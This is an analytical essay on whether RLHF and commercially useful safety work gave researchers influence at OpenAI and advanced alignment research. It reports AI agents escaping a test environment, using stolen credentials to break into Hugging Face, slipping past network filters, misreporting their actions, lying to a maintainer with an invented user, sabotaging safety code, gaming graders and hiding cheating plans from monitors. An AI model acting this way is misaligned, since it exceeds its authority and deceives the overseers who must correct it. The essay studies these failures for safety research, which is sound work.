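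Formal authority grew in the meantime. In September 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a release over safety concerns. Formal power may have little effect in practice, as when Microsoft tested Bing Chat in India without waiting for the joint safety board. OpenAI's most costly known decisions to stop or delay came only in 2026.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI immediately halted some of its frontier model research. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it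 meant to release. It attributed the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI's new rules gave safety staff more power than its Superalignment team ever had. Automatic monitoring now covers training and testing that involve tools, and serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) described this as a requirement to pause immediately, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment experiments to its new secure systems ahead of other work.

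OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. This figure isn't comparable with the Superalignment promise, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything it runs, but monitoring is still a large recurring expense for something customers never see. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan in September to preserve capacity.

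Earlier safety research supplied many of the tools. Some monitors read a model's internal activity using methods from interpretability research, and OpenAI said it was improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour during training. So feedback methods were part of the fix, but had nothing to do with the decision to stop.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI said in its safety overview for the model that it had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

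A second pause followed that month. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a search exercise on 20 September in which an agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and later halted all training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until 1 October.

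OpenAI explained that its *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Reaching a chatbot did little harm, and without a written argument a manager could easily have fixed the filter and continued. Because the safety case stated the assumption, OpenAI had a reason to stop as soon as the assumption proved false. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published a week after the incident, said that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

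Lawmakers and technical experts were also pressing AI companies to slow down before OpenAI halted training of its latest models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the halt hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

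OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do more complex work with less human help, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026)). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standards. It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

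A safety team at OpenAI tested Astra 6.1 when it was nearly finished and found that it fell short, and the company didn't ship it. This comes closest to the influence that advocates of useful safety work hoped for. The decision also had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news broke the day before the company's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He expected people to call it a publicity stunt, but saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

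The case is still weaker than it looks. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a purely commercial company might also have held it back. OpenAI also seems to have judged the agent against its previous model, which had problems too. On the day the news broke, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, but OpenAI kept selling the model.

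OpenAI also said it would build later versions on the same base model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited about two to six weeks longer than planned. Safety staff at OpenAI can evidently have a model fixed before release, but nobody has yet seen whether they could block the release of one that can't be fixed.

### Incidents, law and outside pressure

The table separates what triggered each decision from what useful safety work contributed to it.

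| Decision | What triggered it | What safety work contributed |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT becomes the default, January 2022 | Customers preferred it | The training method |
| Two-week training pause, announced August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Monitors and methods for making training safer |
| Wider halt, September 2026 | An agent reaching the internet, with other incidents under review | The safety case |
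| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | The tests and the objection |

Timing is the best evidence against giving RLHF much credit for the decisions of 2026. RLHF had been making money for OpenAI since 2022. If commercial usefulness were enough to give safety staff influence, they should have had it in early 2024, when OpenAI was refusing Leike's requests for chips. By 2026 the models had become capable enough to break into other companies, and had publicly done so.

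Governments had also begun to intervene. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with approval for each customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A month earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a framework explaining how its safety practices fitted California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. A company that has to document its safety work for regulators needs people to do that work, whether or not their research improves the product.

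Some safety researchers gained influence by leaving. Siddiqui linked OpenAI's more cautious tone in September to resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and the security incidents. Their commercially useful work may have helped indirectly, because people listen to a critic who helped build the system. But these researchers were pressuring the company from outside, which influence inside the lab was supposed to make unnecessary.

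A more modest version of the argument is still plausible. When incidents create demand for safety measures, a company can respond quickly only if it already employs people who know how to monitor, test and retrain its largest models. Commercially useful projects may have kept those people employed and given them access to the models, though OpenAI could also have hired them for other reasons, such as regulation or its own stated mission.

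### Three dismissals in October

Less than two weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of violating policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed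 OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own version. A company can also have good reasons to punish leaks, especially when it is trying to secure dangerous models.

Korbak and Balesni were unusually useful safety researchers. They led a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning, and OpenAI had made such monitoring a central part of its response to the summer's incidents, but their expertise didn't protect their jobs. The dismissals may also make other staff more careful about talking to evaluators, which the three said they feared. OpenAI still went ahead with its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and in November it announced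 agreements with four of them, including METR.

### How usefulness can weaken a safety team

Critics of the influence argument think a company often has more influence on its safety team than the team has on it. When safety researchers invent something that sells, their employer wants more of it, and the people best able to help with the hard safety problems end up improving products. The InstructGPT group, which split off from OpenAI's alignment team, followed this pattern.

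Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's resignation with a plan that fits the criticism. By Kahn's account, they put much more emphasis on testing models then in development than on theoretical approaches to making future ones safe. They also wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". This is a sensible way to improve the next release, but it leaves no obvious place for a researcher who thinks safety and capabilities are in conflict and that the company should slow down.

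Safety staff at OpenAI also had a financial reason to want its products to succeed, because they held equity. Until May 2024, departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it, so speaking out after leaving could have been very expensive. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork.

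A visible safety team can also give a company credibility it hasn't earned. The Superalignment promise suggested to recruits, regulators and the public that OpenAI took the danger seriously, and the company benefited from that impression for ten months while devoting far fewer resources to the work than it had implied. By the standards of the costly-signal report, the promise should have constrained OpenAI. In practice it was so vague that OpenAI faced few consequences for breaking it until former staff talked to reporters.

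This does not show that the researchers would have achieved more elsewhere. The 2026 monitors came partly from watching OpenAI's own coding agents, which is close to product work, and they addressed a danger that turned out to be real. The criticism is more convincing when applied to research with no near-term use, which Superalignment was created to do.

### Founders and employees

Anthropic was meant to avoid this problem. Its founders had worked on both GPT-3 and RLHF at OpenAI, and at their own company they didn't have to win a budget from executives who cared less about safety than they did. In 2023 Anthropic argued that safety research at the frontier requires an institution that can work with large models and puts safety first. It added that research alone isn't enough, because someone has to build the results into real systems quickly.

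Safety researchers had more control as founders than as employees. In 2022, Dario Amodei could decide on his own to keep the first Claude off the market. At OpenAI, Leike couldn't get the chips he had been promised. But founders also face commercial pressure directly, because they have to raise money, pay staff and keep up with rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause without any outside executive forcing it to.

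By August the two companies seemed to have switched positions. OpenAI announced its training pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Anthropic based this claim on a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right, since a company with better safeguards has less need to pause. OpenAI paused after its own agents had attacked another company, so its pause could be a sign of strong safety staff or of earlier neglect.

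Anthropic also changed the position of safety researchers at other labs by giving them another place to work. Leike joined it within weeks of resigning from OpenAI, and Schulman followed that summer. In principle, a company that fears losing such people to a competitor should treat them better, but OpenAI lost both and still disbanded its Superalignment team.

Neither kind of lab can control what its rivals do. According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other labs. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised the company's case for common rules, which was partly that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for the industry to slow down. President Trump, asked about AI in September, said the United States wouldn't be "putting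 on brakes".

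## Whether feedback methods led on to better alignment research

RLHF could still have been worth its side effects on capabilities as a first step toward better alignment research, even if useful safety work earned researchers little influence. Christiano and his colleagues hoped it would lead to ways of supervising work that people can't easily judge, and give them real failures to study. Researchers have since found plenty of failures but made much less progress on supervising such work.

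### The methods that had to wait for larger models

Christiano had expected debate and task decomposition (splitting a hard question into easier parts) to work on Curie, a version of GPT-3 that he later estimated was about 100 times too small. Outsiders estimated that Curie had 6.7 billion parameters, so a model 100 times larger would have 670 billion, nearly four times as many as the largest GPT-3. The ratio is the same if Christiano meant computing power, because OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text. Developers reached that scale in about 2022.

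An early attempt at decomposition fits his account. In 2021 OpenAI had GPT-3 summarise short passages of a book and then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. Most of the final summaries were clearly worse than a person's, but readers who knew the books gave them 5 out of 7 about 15% of the time and 6 out of 7 about 5% of the time.

This delay is why Christiano conceded that waiting for someone else to build RLHF might have cost little.

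### Debate and AI critics

Debate started to work on later models. In 2024 Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested it with questions about a story that the debating models could read but the judge couldn't. The judge saw only the arguments and some quotations that a program had checked. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Model judges did so 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, as supporters of debate had hoped, though sceptics had doubted it.

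Hiding the text from the judge is an artificial way to make a question hard. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debates in which the debaters were stronger models than the judge but had no extra information. The results were mixed, and debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer alone. This result matters more than the one with hidden text because the setup is closer to supervising a superhuman system.

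In 2025 Engels, Baek and colleagues used four games to estimate how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one. They set the gap between the models at 400 Elo points, which means the stronger player would be expected to win about ten games in eleven. Oversight succeeded 52% of the time in debate, but only about 10% when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. Even 52% would be alarmingly low for a system that could do serious damage.

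Debate also has a theoretical problem, because a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that neither side can find the flaw in it. Geoffrey Irving was still working on this problem in 2025, by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, when he and two colleagues published a new version of debate. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win it without needing far more computing power than its opponent. The proof is progress, but nobody has shown that the assumptions hold for large language models.

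AI critics are the clearest case of RLHF leading directly to a better form of oversight. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. In 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train a critic for computer code, partly on bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, people preferred the model's critique to a paid human reviewer's 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that weren't there, though less often when a person worked with it.

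More recent work uses models to investigate other models. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to question target models and identify the bad behaviour researchers had planted in them. They first rewarded the auditor according to how concerning its findings were, then according to whether its answer was right or wrong. It learned to cheat on both, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. Basing the reward on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same target worked better. With that reward and some harmless targets mixed in, the small model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

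The fix was a pairwise comparison, the same basic method as in the 2017 backflip experiment. Rosu and Wang could check the results because they had planted the behaviour themselves, but an auditor examining a real model has no known answers to check against.

### Weak supervisors and written principles

OpenAI's Superalignment team approached the problem of supervision by analogy. People will be weaker than the systems they supervise, so in December 2023 Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested whether a weak model could supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as able as GPT-2 and measured how much of the gap between the two it recovered:

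$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak supervisor's accuracy, $s$ is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the supervisor's labels, and $c$ is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 76% and 80%, the strong model recovers 80% of the gap between $w$ and $c$.

That was roughly the best result on ordinary language tasks, so a strong model can learn what its supervisor meant and not only copy the supervisor's mistakes. The recovery was usually about 10% on predicting which answer people would prefer. Reward models are trained to make this prediction, so the method did worst on the task most relevant to replacing RLHF.

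Training on written principles has gone further in practice. Constitutional AI used principles to label answers, and OpenAI later trained models to reason about a written policy before acting. In September 2025, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on covert actions, such as withholding information or secretly breaking rules. Training o3 on principles against deception cut its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not treat a situation as a test.

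In June 2026 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including some on subjects the training didn't cover. The gains also persisted under attempts to pressure the model into behaving badly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* called the approach fundamentally different from Anthropic's constitutional method, although both start from someone's description of good behaviour. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on an open 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model but got much weaker ones on other models. They suspected that their training data wasn't good enough and that newer models had less room to improve.

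AI systems can now do some of this research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to address ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and they still worked on models more than four times larger. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because public benchmarks can measure success. They left out the problem that RLHF was supposed to lead towards, which is how to supervise work that people can't judge. An automated researcher can make the same undetected mistakes as any other model if the people checking its work can miss them.

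### Flattery, persuasion and cheating

The failures of feedback methods are better documented than the remedies. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic traced sycophancy, the habit of flattering users, to the reward used in training. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote several replies to a user who believed each one. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a short, truthful correction 95% of the time. The correction's brevity might have lowered its score, so the researchers also tested corrections with a full explanation. On the hardest misconceptions, the flattering reply still scored higher almost half the time. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

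The experiment's strength is that it tested the reward model itself, so it found a fault in what training rewards as well as in what the assistant does. It doesn't show that feedback is the only cause, since Ren and colleagues found the same tendency in base models.

A worse failure is a wrong answer that convinces the evaluator. In 2024 Wen, Zhong and colleagues used RLHF to train a model on programming problems, with a reward that checked programs imperfectly, as people do. They gave programmers a few minutes to decide whether each program worked, and compared their verdicts with the results of a full set of tests. After RLHF the model was hardly better at the task, but the programmers accepted wrong programs 18 percentage points more often. The new programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and passed the tests the programmers thought of.

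The model learned to deceive without being told to, because RLHF rewarded it for exploiting gaps in what people check, as had happened with the copied summaries of 2019. Methods for detecting deliberately planted deception did not work on this kind. The experiment is good evidence for Christiano's belief that researchers learn things from a working system that they can't learn from argument, and it is also evidence that the system had the flaw people had predicted.

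*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it in real coding environments where those hacks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on tasks unrelated to passing tests. When asked to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed 75–90% of the wider misbehaviour, although it kept cheating. The model had apparently learned something about what sort of system it was, as well as how to cheat on tests.

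The cheating occurred on automated tests, with no human raters involved, so RLHF contributed to it at most by giving labs experience with reinforcement learning on language models.

### Models that side with the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which is a form of cheating, from *reward-seeking*, a motive that is easy to confuse with it. A reward-seeking model works out what will earn a high reward and acts on that. For example, a model that decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. That reason for behaving well disappears when nobody is grading.

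Reward-seeking is hard to measure because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that cares about the developer's wishes acts the same as one that cares about the grade. Asking a model directly is unreliable, since it may recognise the question as a test.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whose preferences a model follows by changing what it believed. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the model on different sets. In one set, OpenAI's grader favored one style of code and users or OpenAI's leaders favored the opposite. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If the two copies write different code, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

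The researchers made two authorities disagree because an earlier version of the test had failed. In that version, they built a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leaders, then taught it only that European law preferred a certain style. The model inferred that the leaders supported the law and changed its code to match. With the two authorities in disagreement, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

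They measured the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often a behaviour appears when the model believes the grader likes it and the other authority doesn't, and $p_2$ is how often it appears when those beliefs are reversed. A positive $\Delta$ means the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

They applied the test to versions of o3 from different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while preferences between the other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

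| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for the later version and roughly doubled them for the earlier one. The later version broke the promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, so it seems to have already assumed that finishing was what counted.

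The result covers one company's model, mostly on coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. Olmo's training was probably much lighter than o3's, so the effect may need more training or a more capable model. It could also depend on details of OpenAI's run that outsiders can't see.

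A likely explanation is that seeking reward works in every environment, while most tricks work in only one. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 training attempts. If they are all in one environment, a trick specific to that environment and the general habit of guessing what the grader will reward can each be rewarded up to 10,000 times. If the lab spreads the attempts evenly over 100 environments, each trick can be rewarded at most 100 times, but the general habit can still be rewarded 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant by the end even when it is rare at the start.

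In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turned such arguments into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. This is awkward for developers because they usually add varied examples to correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson, and a model that correctly guesses what its graders want will pass every new example too.

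### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto at the invitation of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and no person could stop them, just as no individual could stop the US military. In the interview with Patel that month, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and much higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

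Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that both men described RLHF as a temporary fix. In Field's paraphrase, training gives a model an incentive to get a high score and doesn't teach it to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that had posted malicious code during a UK government evaluation. It lied to the person who maintained the software and invented a second user to support its case. The agent deceived a human to finish a task, but it is harder to tell whether a desire for high scores caused this, since an agent that simply wanted to complete the task might have done the same.

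In 2023 he had defended RLHF against people who thought it was hopeless. He wrote that whether deception would emerge despite simple countermeasures was a completely open question, and that existing arguments couldn't justify being 90% confident that it would, rather than 50%. He thought solving practical problems one at a time gave a good chance of aligning slightly superhuman systems and would make the remaining problems easier to work on.

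The lectures contradict this less than the headlines suggest. He never expected simple RLHF to be enough, and in 2023 he asked for experiments on models that mislead their overseers, which researchers have since run. He also said that progress on RLHF doesn't automatically count as progress on alignment. But RLHF is valuable as a first step only if the later steps arrive in time. In 2023 he expected most of the useful safety work to come when systems were close to being dangerous. By his own forecast, systems have now reached that point, and he told Patel that better graders will help only for the next few generations of models. RLHF may therefore not have brought the benefits he hoped for, even if his argument for it was sound.

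### Whether RLHF hides problems or exposes them

Critics have long objected that RLHF removes the visible symptoms of misalignment but leaves the cause in place. They say this makes the problem harder to study and gives companies a false sense of safety. In 2023 Christiano replied that researchers can still study the problem by training models without RLHF, or with a weak overseer whose mistakes a stronger one can catch. He also thought that companies without RLHF would cover up problems by cruder means, and that it was too optimistic to expect embarrassing chatbots to force anyone to find a deep solution.

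Later experiments used the techniques he described. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 that had never received safety training. Wen and colleagues used hurried programmers as the weak overseer and a full set of tests as the strong one.

But the critics were right that feedback training can hide misbehaviour without removing it. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model ordinary RLHF safety training on chat questions, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat. The model learned to stop writing them down but still cheated.

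Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) described the same split in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He argued that the friendly part of a model that talks to users doesn't seem to control the part that acts. He compared the friendly part to a German ambassador who sincerely wanted peace with the Soviet Union and learned of the 1941 invasion only hours before it began. The comparison goes further than the evidence, because nobody has found two separate parts inside a model. But MacDiarmid's results show that good behaviour in conversation is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

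Tests are also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that versions of its models from late in capabilities training reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that its researchers couldn't always tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said in Toronto that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

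Whether RLHF hides or exposes a failure therefore depends on how much access the observer has to the model. Researchers inside a lab can compare a model before and after safety training, read its reasoning and change its beliefs. Customers, regulators and most outside scientists see only the finished model, in which RLHF can hide failures.

False confidence is harder to measure, but there are signs of it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Others have become more optimistic because RLHF keeps working. One forum writer complained that this makes little sense, because people who expected RLHF to fail on much stronger systems had always expected it to seem to work on weaker ones. Another participant replied that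 models such as Claude 3 Opus had behaved decently in a wider range of unfamiliar situations than pessimists predicted in 2022. He valued this evidence at about one bit, enough to double the odds of a good outcome. That adjustment is reasonable, but it is far from enough to justify relaxing.

### Whether researchers could have used other people's methods

Most of these discoveries didn't require alignment researchers to have invented RLHF. Khan and colleagues studied debate with commercial models that anyone could pay to use, and Wen and colleagues worked with small open models. Once companies were selling chatbots trained on feedback, any competent group could look for flattery and persuasive errors in them.

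Some people, including Dan H, had wanted to leave RLHF to companies and have safety researchers concentrate on how it would fail. A sensible reply was that companies wouldn't try every variation. For example, Redwood Research, a nonprofit, spent much of 2021 and 2022 trying to make a text classifier's failures extremely rare, which was more than any customer was asking for.

The most worrying results needed access to a frontier lab. Højmark and colleagues relied on unfinished versions of o3, and MacDiarmid and colleagues used Anthropic's training environments. The failed replication on Olmo suggests that public models may not show the same effects. But a researcher could have gained that access by joining a lab after someone else had built the method, or by working with one, as the Apollo researchers did with OpenAI.

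Starting early did give researchers experience. Leike went from the 2017 paper to OpenAI's code critic and the weak-to-strong experiments, and Irving has worked on debate since 2017. They might have learned as much, though later, by working on a method that others had invented. If RLHF would otherwise have appeared in 2022 or 2023, alignment research would have lost the summarising experiments, the first AI critics and a few years of practice. It would have lost little of the work on debate with capable models, persuasive errors or reward-seeking, because nearly all of that work came after ChatGPT.
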